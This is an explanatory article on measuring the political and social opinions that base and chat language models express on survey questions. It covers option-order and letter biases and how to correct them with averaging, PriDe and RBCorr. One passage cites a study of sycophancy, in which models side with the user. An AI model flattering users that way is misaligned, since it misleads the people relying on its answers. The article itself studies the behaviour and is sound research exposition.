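# Eliciting opinions from base and chat language models: option order, option labels and forced choice

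## How a language model is made to answer a survey question

Researchers give questions from public opinion surveys to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn which views the models express on matters like gun laws, immigration or religion. Many also want to know at which stage of training those views arose. Because these questions have no correct answer, researchers measure how the model's answers are distributed over the listed options and compare that distribution with the answers of human respondents. The results depend on how they format the question, what they count as the answer, and whether they use a base model or a chat model.

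### Base models and chat models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These next-token probabilities add up to one. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability would fall on "Paris", with a little on "a" or "the". To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step on the longer text.

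Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the tokens that came next. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is a base model, which continues documents. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 might well continue with requests to explain climate change and then the big bang to a six-year-old. This is useless as a reply but sensible as a prediction, since the original request could easily appear in a list of similar ones.

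A chat model is a base model that has had further training, called post-training, to make it follow instructions and converse. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version of the method, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Paid workers wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The workers also ranked alternative outputs. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which output a worker would prefer, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model rated highly. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two stages together used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data used in pretraining, yet the workers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter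 GPT-3.

The distinction between base and chat models is not sharp. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant if the user lays out the text as a dialogue and lets the model fill in the assistant's lines. On Anthropic's theory, post-training then refines the assistant character without changing its basic nature. When given a survey question, a base model predicts what some unspecified writer would answer, while a chat model answers as a particular character shaped by its developers.

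### One question, step by step

The usual way of asking comes from multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a question from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, about how much easy legal access to guns adds to gun violence in the United States. Below the question, each option appears on its own line after a letter, its option label: "A" for "A great deal", "B" for "A fair amount", "C" for "Not too much", "D" for "Not at all" and "E" for "Refused". The last line is "Answer:", with nothing after it.

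That blank lets the method work on a base model because it makes the text look like a quiz or questionnaire, and such documents tend to continue with a letter. The researchers look up the probability of each label as the next token and take those probabilities as the answer, so the model does not need to write anything. This is called first-token reading.

The software reports each probability as a natural logarithm, where 0 would mean certainty and every step of 1 downward divides the probability by about 2.7. Santurkar and colleagues set "Refused" aside, undo the logarithm for the other labels, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. If $\ell_i$ is the log probability of label $i$, the model's share for that option is

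$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The results for the gun question are as follows. The human column is from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 25 March & Wave 26 April* (2017), which gives the answers of 3,930 people.

| Label and option | Log probability | Probability | Rescaled share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A great deal | −0.6 | 0.549 | 55% | 30% |
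| B. A fair amount | −0.8 | 0.449 | 45% | 29% |
| C. Not too much | −13.4 | 0.0000015 | under 0.001% | 27% |
| D. Not at all | −14.8 | 0.0000004 | under 0.001% | 13% |

The model in this example is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and the prompt gave it the role of a Democrat. The human respondents belong to all parties, so the comparison only illustrates the arithmetic. Four in ten Americans chose one of the lower two options, to which the model gave almost no probability. Despite the mismatch in party, this contrast is typical of the model.

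Rescaling yields a tidy distribution even when the model put most of its probability on tokens that are not labels. Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked how much probability fell on the labels. The share varied between models and was notably high for those trained with human feedback. In general it was at least 30 percent on average, which they considered reasonable, but at 30 percent the rescaled figures describe less than a third of what the model predicted. OpenAI's service returned only the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, returned only 10, so when a label was missing from the list the researchers had to fill in an upper bound on its probability.

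### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two studies from 2023 made this procedure common. For the first, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 questions and the answers of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some base models and some tuned on human feedback.

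To compare a model with a group of people they needed a measure that respects the order of the options. If everybody answers "A great deal", a model that answers "A fair amount" is closer to the mark than one that answers "Not at all". They chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability one has to move, multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel, to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ options the greatest possible distance is $N-1$, and the alignment score over a set of questions $Q$ is

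$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right).$$

In the gun example, turning the model's distribution into the human one means moving about 0.25 of the probability from A to B, 0.40 from B to C and 0.13 from C to D, a total of 0.78. Dividing that by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

Averaged over the whole dataset, each of the 60 groups resembled the general public more closely than any of the models did. The models trained with human feedback were meant to be better aligned with people, but they tended to resemble the public less than the base models did. The base models came closest to respondents with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income respondents. AI21's tuned model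 behaved like a base model, so human feedback does not always produce this shift. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups OpenAI's tuned models most resembled correspond to the reported demographics of the workers who supplied the feedback. Other researchers have since disputed what the base models' group rankings mean.

The tuned models also spread probability across the options differently. On most questions text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single option, a level of agreement no group of people shows. Its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99 percent. Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with an exaggerated version of each group, in which everyone gives the group's most common answer, and found that it matched the exaggerated liberals and moderates. A researcher who looked only at the model's top answers would have concluded that it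 represented Democrats well.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach beyond the United States. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international research project. They tested one chat model, which their employer, Anthropic, had trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a related method that uses a written list of principles. Since a chat model is built for conversation, they began its reply for it with a sentence about which option it would select if it had to, and stopped at an open bracket so that the next token would be a letter.

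Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. This distance measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average, and it does not depend on the order of the options. If all respondents chose "A great deal", a model that put all its probability on "A fair amount" would get the same score as one that put it all on "Not at all". OpinionQA's measure would give them 0.67 and 0. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

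By default the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Here too the answers were often lopsided. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy 1.35 percent, against 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians. The result also moved easily with the prompt. On sex between unmarried adults, the option "Morally unacceptable" got 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent once the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond. About 31 percent of actual Russians chose it. (In the default case the model's written answer went on to disclaim any personal beliefs, which the letter alone would never have revealed.)

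Only OpinionQA can serve as evidence of what human feedback does to a model's opinions, because GlobalOpinionQA includes no base model, although people sometimes cite both studies for this. Durmus and colleagues did vary the amount of RLHF in GlobalOpinionQA, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. Both studies are early and tested old models. OpinionQA covers GPT-3 and closely related models, so its figures should not be applied to the models people use now.

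### Pretraining or post-training

Researchers still compare base and chat models, even after those early systems, because the comparison bears on an ongoing dispute about whether a model gets its values from the text it learned to predict or from the people and data that turned it into an assistant. If the base model already leans the same way as the chat model, a developer who wants to change that lean has to look at the pretraining text. Otherwise, the developer has to look at the much smaller body of post-training data.

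In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three families of models whose training text can be inspected. They classified samples of the training documents by political stance and asked the models to respond to statements from European voting-advice tools. They then compared the stances in the documents with those of the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and found a correlation of 0.88. The match was already present in most of the base models and persisted through post-training.

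In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) emphasize the role of post-training. They collected free-text answers to 550 questions from Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at regular intervals during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers early and by a large amount. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly became more neutral and moved 0.15 toward support. They report that later training on ranked preferences rarely changed the models' stances much, although one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, a sizable shift compared with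 the 0.38 from fine-tuning on WildChat.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation over eight issues measures only which issues a model favours more than others. It stays the same if post-training pulls every stance toward neutrality by the same proportion. Bhatia and colleagues measured that pull and left the contribution of pretraining to future work. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they sampled, with the highest ratio, more than six to one, in a fine-tuning set. One would therefore expect a left-leaning chat model from either pretraining or post-training, so the data do not cleanly separate the effects of the two stages.

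Whether neutral answers are counted can change which of two models scores higher. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, compares three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, neutral responses rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 for Qwen. For Qwen, tuning slightly lowered the paper's agreement score, from 56.5 to 54.2 percent, when neutral and unsure responses were counted. When they were excluded, tuning raised the score from 63.0 to 70.3.

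### Response effects in human surveys

Pollsters knew long before language models that the form of a question affects the answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes the main effects. People who fill in a questionnaire themselves tend to pick options near the top of the list (a first-option or primacy effect), while people surveyed by telephone more often pick the options they heard last (a recency effect). Some respondents, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Pew's remedy is to ask respondents to choose between two opposing statements.

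Listing options also affects the answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, 58 percent of voters chose the economy as the issue that had mattered most to them when it was on a list of five. When voters had to answer in their own words, only 35 percent named the economy, and 43 percent gave an answer that was not on the list.

Order effects among people are usually modest. In 21 surveys on its American Trends Panel, Pew Research Center (2019) found an average effect of about 3 percentage points for questions that let respondents tick several items, though it also describes a case of 15 points. Pew shuffles the options for each respondent, which spreads the bias evenly over the options but doesn't remove it from each person's answers. It generally doesn't shuffle scales such as "excellent" to "poor", because the order helps people place themselves, but it may reverse the scale for half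 the sample. The gun survey's questionnaire includes instructions to reverse the answer options for several questions, but not for the one in the table above. Everyone presumably read "A great deal" first, so the human shares may contain a small primacy effect of their own.

When a language model is given the list once, in one order, no second half of the sample sees another order to balance it. The first option is also normally labelled "A", so a high score for it could come from its content, its place in the list (position bias) or its letter (label bias). Both of the 2023 studies reshuffled the options and reported that their main conclusions held. Santurkar and colleagues relettered the shuffled list from the top, so "A" still came first and both biases could still favour the same option. Durmus and colleagues describe keeping each option's letter with it as it moved. Under that design,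 a bias toward "A" would have favoured the same answer in every order.

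## Testing and correcting for the position and letter of an option

To find out whether the layout of a question affects a model's answer, researchers ask the question several times and change only the layout. A question with two answers, such as whether gun laws should be "stricter" or "not stricter", has four possible layouts:

| Layout | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. Stricter | B. Not stricter |
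| 2 | A. Not stricter | B. Stricter |
| 3 | B. Stricter | A. Not stricter |
| 4 | B. Not stricter | A. Stricter |

For two options, the reshuffling by Santurkar and colleagues amounts to comparing layouts 1 and 2, and the method Durmus and colleagues describe to comparing layouts 1 and 4. But separating opinion, position and letter takes all four layouts.

### Defining the biases

Most studies keep the letters in alphabetical order and move only the options. With $k$ options there are $k!$ possible orders, which makes 2 for two options and 24 for four. Let $P_\pi(\ell)$ be the model's rescaled probability for label $\ell$ when the options stand in order $\pi$. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, define

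$$\text{A-bias} = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}.$$

Over the full set of orders, every option carries the letter "A" equally often. A model that responded only to the content of the options would therefore give "A" an average of $1/k$, and any excess is bias. The same runs also yield the adjusted response, for which the researchers follow each option $o$ through all the orders and average its probability:

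$$\bar{R}(o) = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi} P_\pi(\text{label of } o \text{ in order } \pi).$$

Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 in layout 1 and 0.70 in layout 2. The average for "A" is 0.75, so the A-bias is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. "Stricter" gets 0.80 in layout 1 and the remaining 0.30 in layout 2, so its adjusted response is the average of the two, 0.55. A researcher who used only layout 1 would report 80 percent support for stricter laws, and one who used only layout 2 would report 30 percent.

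The 0.25 could come from the letter, from the top position, or from both. To split it, one has to vary the letters independently of the positions. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all combinations of option order and letter order, the two biases are

$$\text{position bias}(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{option in position } j)\big] - \frac{1}{k},$$

$$\text{label bias}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{option labelled } \ell)\big] - \frac{1}{k}.$$

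Rotating the options and the letters separately is enough to balance position and letter. For $k$ options, this takes $k^2$ prompts (4 for two options, 16 for four), and each option appears exactly once in every combination of position and letter. Balancing of this kind cannot reveal verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative verdict that remains after position, word and label are balanced.

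### Letter or position

The best-known attempt to separate the two biases is *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). It tested 20 models on factual questions from three test sets, including MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions. Moving all the correct answers to one letter changed the scores a great deal. Llama-30B, a base model, scored 53.1 percent on the original test, 68.2 percent with every correct answer at "A" and 41.2 percent with every correct answer at "D". GPT-3.5-turbo, a chat model, scored highest with the correct answers at "C" (74.2 percent) and lowest with them at "D" (60.9 percent).

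Zheng and colleagues measured the imbalance by grouping questions by the letter of the correct answer and computing the share the model got right in each group. They call the standard deviation of these shares RStd. A model with no bias would do about equally well at every letter, so its RStd would be near 0. GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd on MMLU was 5.5 percentage points.

They then printed the letters in a random sequence, such as B, D, A, C, so that any letter could stand in any position. If position had caused the imbalance between letters, it should have disappeared, but RStd only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out the option it chose, RStd fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias is the main cause.

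The removal test also changes how the answer is read. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues compared the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. Some of the drop may come from that change. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem, but the odd lettering made the prompt less natural, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2 to 63.9 percent.

After the letters were removed, the imbalance was slight for Llama-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo but still pronounced for Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. For two Llama 2 models, it grew slightly on two of the test sets, which suggests that their label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other out. A model can therefore look unbiased in the standard layout and still respond to both letter and position.

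Models also show a label effect on survey questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models and found that a bias toward the option labeled "A" persisted when they randomized the position of "A". This bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

Letters may also reduce position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models wrote multiple-choice questions instead of answering them, and they put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. The task is different, but the result is a reason not to assume that an unlettered list is free of position bias.

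Simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce GPT-3.5-turbo's bias. Labelling the options with numbers instead of letters gave an RStd of 3.8, while putting the letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias gave 6.1, slightly worse than without the instruction.

### Size and direction in recent models

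Two recent studies found that models favour the end of the list when they answer survey questions. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine instruction-tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They altered the wording or the options in ten ways, from typing errors to reversed scales, and collected over 167,000 answers. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first, and Llama-3.1-8B did so about twenty times as often. Larger models were generally more robust, but all were affected. The answers changed most when the researchers both paraphrased the question and reversed the options.

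Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, flipped the answer scale for half of their samples, also on World Values Survey questions. They converted all answers to a common scale from 0 to 1, on which an unbiased model would have the same mean under both orders. The means differed by about 0.20. When the prompt told the model to answer as a liberal, for example, the mean was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the flipped one. Every group they simulated shifted toward whichever options came later. They tested only Phi-3-mini, a small chat model, and versions of it fine-tuned on Reddit posts, so 0.20 is not a general estimate for language models.

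The large models of 2026 are less sensitive to option position on factual questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers in MMLU to each letter in turn and measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. When the models answered directly, without examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for the far larger DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V4's fell to 1.5 points. The bias was larger outside English. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

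These gaps can't be assumed to be as small for opinion questions. If a model can answer an exam question correctly, it is likely to choose the same option wherever that option appears, and reasoning helps it find the answer. An opinion question may not favor one option so strongly. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, found that within a test, answers changed with the order mainly on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. Such near-ties are to be expected on contested political questions.

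Other studies report a bias in the opposite direction. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 12B's answers to OpinionQA questions were closest to human answers when the option that normally comes first was moved to the end, which is consistent with a modest bias toward the first position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score outputs during RLHF. All but one favoured the first option over the last. The exception, built on the DeBERTa model, strongly favoured the last option.

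The studies disagree partly because the researchers moved different things. A model can be biased toward both the label "A" and the end of the list, and reversing the list once cannot separate the two biases. If the labels stay in place while the options move, each option's position and label change together. If each label moves with its option, a bias toward the label "1" favours the same answer in both orders. The main text and the appendix of Rupprecht and colleagues' paper differ on whether the numbers moved with the options, so it is unclear whether they measured position bias alone or a mixture of position and label bias.

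The answer format can also change which position a model favours. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to side with the user, includes an audit of option order. Order had a clear effect in 20 of 90 combinations, most of them involving OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The effect favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when the model restated its view openly, but the last-listed option by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions and by 12.9 points under forced choice.

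Examples in the prompt can also change the direction of the bias. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama-30B tended to avoid "C" with no examples and leaned toward it with five. In Li and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.2's gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points with five examples. Neither first nor last options gain consistently, so a researcher has to measure the bias for the specific model, prompt and questions.

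### Measuring order effects when no answer is correct

RStd requires correct answers, which opinion questions lack. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which tests cultural values using questions with two defensible answers, lists measures that don't require correct answers. One measure is how often a model chooses the first-listed option when every question is asked in both orders. A model with no position bias will do so half the time overall. Another is a count of the questions on which the model's choice changes when the options swap places, which the paper calls the conflict rate.

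For their own benchmark, they ran the main test on 20 models with the options in a fixed order because a pilot had found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of the pilot's size or results. They could identify the answer that counts toward the score in 141 questions, and it came second in 129 of them. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score higher for that reason alone. They plan to repeat the test in both orders for some of the models.

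Ok and colleagues generalize these measures to more options. They ask each question once per rotation, so that every option appears once under every letter. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes at least once. The positional skew describes how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If $f$ is the distribution of all answers over the letters, $g$ is the distribution for the questions that flip, and SD is the standard deviation across letters, then

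$$\text{SD}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \text{SD}(g).$$

This holds exactly because a question that never flips adds one answer to every letter, so it cannot make the totals uneven. Two models can have the same product for different reasons. A flip rate of 0.60 with a skew of 0.05 gives 0.03, and so does a flip rate of 0.15 with a skew of 0.20. The first model's answers flip on most questions but don't strongly favour any letter, while the second model's answers flip on few questions but heavily favour certain letters when they do.

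For opinion research, the flip rate is more informative than the overall total, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the total. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), using one fixed option order misstated how often the model chose "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points overall. Yet on 7.8 percent of the questions, the model switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the order changed. If the questions had been about policy issues, the average would have been accurate, but the reported stance on about one issue in thirteen would have depended on the option order.

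### Averaging over orders

The most direct correction is to ask the question in every order and take the adjusted response. This works with written answers as well as probabilities, and it balances position and letter without assuming how their effects combine. It requires $k!$ prompts for $k$ options, which is 24 for four options and 5,040 for seven. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, which they had to pay for.

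To reduce the number of prompts from $k!$ to $k$, Zheng and colleagues use only the cyclic orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every option still appears once in every position, but the options keep the same neighbours in almost every order, so the method doesn't balance any effect of one option following another. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of $k$ orders that also paired each option with each letter once, which suggests that neighbours mattered little on their factual questions.

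Rotating the options of a survey scale can break their order, as in "Not too much", "Not at all", "A great deal", "A fair amount", a sequence pollsters would not use. Reversing the scale keeps the options in sequence and requires only two prompts. Williams and colleagues corrected their results by using the reversed scale for half of the samples and converting those answers back to the original order.

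Reversal leaves some of the bias in place, however. Ok and colleagues examined a version of it that multiplies an option's probabilities in the two orders. With four options, the first and last options each carry "A" in one order and "D" in the other, and the two middle options each carry "B" and "C". This makes the comparison between "A great deal" and "Not at all" fair, but the comparison between "A great deal" and "A fair amount" is still affected by any preference for the outer or inner letters. In their four-option tests, the remaining bias had on average about half the spread of the original letter preferences.

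Combining the two orders by multiplication removed about a third of the flips in Ok and colleagues' tests, but the models settled on a wrong answer for many of the questions. The share of questions that a model got wrong in every order rose by 6.2 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. Opinion questions have no answer key to reveal such errors, so a stable answer after correction doesn't prove that the researcher has found the model's opinion.

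Many commercial services return only text. Didenko and colleagues point out that reordering the options is the only one of these remedies that works with such services, since the others need token probabilities. They also cite a comparison in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. It agreed with human judges 62.5 percent of the time with three samples in each of two orders, and 60.9 percent with six samples in one order. When the number of samples is limited, it is better to vary the order than to repeat the same prompt.

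### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

If a model's pull toward each label is roughly constant, one can estimate it once and remove it from every answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, do this with a content-free prompt. They were working with prompts that contain a few solved examples, and had found that GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent among the examples, answers that came near the end, and words that are common in general. They keep the prompt as it is, replace the question with "N/A", and read the probability $\hat{p}_i$ of each label. Since the input has no content, any preference should be bias. They then divide it out of the real answer:

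$$p_i^{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p_i/\hat{p}_i}{\sum_j p_j/\hat{p}_j}.$$

Estimating the bias with an empty question takes one or a few extra prompts per format, however many questions there are. It assumes that the bias is the same for real questions, which is often false. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. When "N/A" replaces both sentences, the model leans toward answering yes, probably because the two texts match. The paper's method instead averages the label probabilities over a batch of real questions.

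Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared such corrections on factual questions. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, content-free calibration raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points. On MMLU's four-option questions, it lowered accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points and made the distribution of answers over the letters much less even. Opinion surveys look more like MMLU, so content-free calibration is a poor default for them.

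PriDe, the method of Zheng and colleagues, estimates the bias from real questions without needing their correct answers. Its name stands for debiasing with prior estimation, the prior being the model's preference for a label before content plays any role. Let $d_i$ be the $i$-th label and $o_{\pi(i)}$ the option that carries it in order $\pi$. The method assumes that the observed probability is the product of a prior for the label and a preference for the content,

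$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, \pi) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q)\,P_{\text{debiased}}(o_{\pi(i)} \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. One then averages over the cyclic orders. Because each label carries each option exactly once, the options contribute the same amount to every label's average, and this common amount disappears on rescaling. Only the prior is left:

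$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i \mid q) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\pi}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q, \pi)\right).$$

Softmax means undoing the logarithm and rescaling to a sum of one. Zheng and colleagues compute this prior on a small sample, for instance 5 percent of the questions, and average the results into a general prior $\tilde{P}_{\text{prior}}$. They ask the remaining questions once, in the normal order, and correct each answer by division:

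$$P_{\text{debiased}}(o_i \mid q) \propto \frac{P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid q)}{\tilde{P}_{\text{prior}}(d_i)}.$$

With four options and a 5 percent sample, the method uses an average of about 1.15 prompts per question. The prior includes position bias as well as label bias, because each letter always has the same position in the standard layout.

In the gun-law example, the logarithmic average corresponds to $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.70} = 0.748$ for "A" and $\sqrt{0.20 \times 0.30} = 0.245$ for "B". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give a prior of 0.753 for "A" and 0.247 for "B". Dividing the probabilities in layout 1 by this prior and rescaling again gives "stricter" a probability of 0.57. Layout 2 gives the same result.

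That agreement is guaranteed here because the prior comes from the same two-option question, but a general prior doesn't guarantee it. Ok and colleagues found that PriDe reduced the positional skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Their data don't show whether this is because the estimate is imprecise, because the pull varies from question to question, or because it doesn't combine with content as the method assumes. PriDe therefore makes totals over many questions fairer but is less reliable for a model's answer to a single question. Using PriDe first and then multiplying each order by its reversal reduced both the skew and the flip rate.

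RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, also works with logarithms. They take a calibration set $C$ of 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly spread over the labels, average the log probability of each label, and subtract that average from the label's log probability on every other question:

$$\ell_i^{\text{corrected}}(q) = \ell_i(q) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\ell_i(c).$$

They tested it on 12 models, six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base models and the smaller models generally had the more uneven answers before correction. (Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, by contrast, found similar A-bias in base and tuned models on survey questions.)

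Correction can greatly change a comparison between base and tuned models. On bAbI, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.0 percent and the tuned version 86.6. After correction, they scored 87.9 and 88.7. Almost all of the original gap came from how the models answered rather than what they could work out from the text. Most gains were much smaller, and on MMLU the correction changed each version's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

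RBCorr needs a change for opinion questions, which have no correct answers to spread evenly across the labels. If researchers calibrated it on survey questions in their printed order, and "A" usually meant "agree", it would subtract a real tendency to agree as if it were label bias. Researchers can avoid this by showing the model each calibration question in every cyclic order of its options. The bias estimate is then nearly the same as PriDe's.

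The two papers disagree on whether one can reuse an estimate. Zheng and colleagues report that PriDe's priors transfer reasonably well between subject areas, with a slight loss of accuracy when the areas are very different. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By that strict standard, 22 percent of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did 10 percent of those between models or between prompt formats. An estimate made on a chat model is therefore unlikely to suit its base model, so each model needs a separate estimate.

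The table compares the costs for a question with four options.

| Method | Prompts per question | Works with text only | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | Yes | None about how the biases combine |
| Cyclic orders | 4 | Yes | Neighbouring options have no effect |
| Order and reversal | 2 | Yes, if averaged | The pulls on the two ends of the list cancel |
| Content-free prompt | 1, plus a few per format | No | An empty question has the same pull as a real one |
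| PriDe | About 1.15 | No | The pull is constant and multiplies with content |
| RBCorr | 1, plus calibration questions | No | The calibration answers are evenly spread |

### When averaging hides a preference

In the gun-law example, averaging the probabilities gave 0.55 for "stricter", while PriDe gave 0.57. With two options, PriDe's calculation for a single question is the same as averaging log-odds. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two probabilities for "stricter", 0.80 and 0.30, have log-odds of 1.39 and −0.85. Their average, 0.27, converts to a probability of 0.57.

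The difference is small here but grows with the strength of the label bias. Suppose a model has a label bias of 4 in log-odds toward "A" and a preference of 1 for "stricter" (again a hypothetical case and an original calculation). In layout 1, where "A" is "stricter", the two add up to 5, so "stricter" gets a probability of 0.993. In layout 2, where "A" is "not stricter", "A" has log-odds of 4 − 1 = 3 and a probability of 0.953, which leaves 0.047 for "stricter". The average of 0.993 and 0.047 is 0.52, so a researcher who averages the probabilities would report that the model has practically no opinion. Removing the label bias on the log-odds scale leaves the preference of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73.

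Averaging the two layouts hides the preference because the letter nearly decides the answer in both, leaving probabilities near 0 and 1, where the content can move them only slightly. A preference of 2 in log-odds would give a probability of 0.88 without the label bias, but the average here is 0.56. An adjusted response close to even can therefore mean that a model has no preference or that a strong label bias has hidden one. This matters particularly for base models, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these models' adjusted responses to a census questionnaire were nearly even.

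The figure of 0.73 is correct only if preference, letter and position add in log-odds. Layouts 1 and 2 alone can't test this, because one preference and one pull can always explain two measurements. With all four layouts, the test is whether the average log-odds for "stricter" over layouts 1 and 2 equals the average over layouts 3 and 4, as it must if the effects add. If the two averages clearly differ, the effects don't add, and the log-odds figure is not a trustworthy estimate of the preference.

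Log-odds are also sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. Replacing a probability of 0.007 with 0.001 barely changes an ordinary average, but it changes the log-odds by about 2, twice the size of the preference in the example. This is a serious weakness when a service reports only the most likely tokens and the researcher has to fill in the missing probabilities. The problem is worse with written answers, because an option with a probability of 0.007 will often not appear in a hundred samples, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. The average of the probabilities is still usable in these cases, but it describes how the model answers when the layout varies at random. If the label bias is strong, this can be far from how the model would answer without it.

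## Judging whether a base model's corrected answers still carry an opinion

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, many base models gave almost the same probability to every answer. The researchers concluded that comparing models with human groups mostly shows how evenly the groups' own answers are spread. Such even probabilities mean either that the model has no opinion on the question or that the question format fails to bring one out. Other researchers have found that a base model can predict how individual people vote, which is hard to reconcile with the model having no opinion to express.

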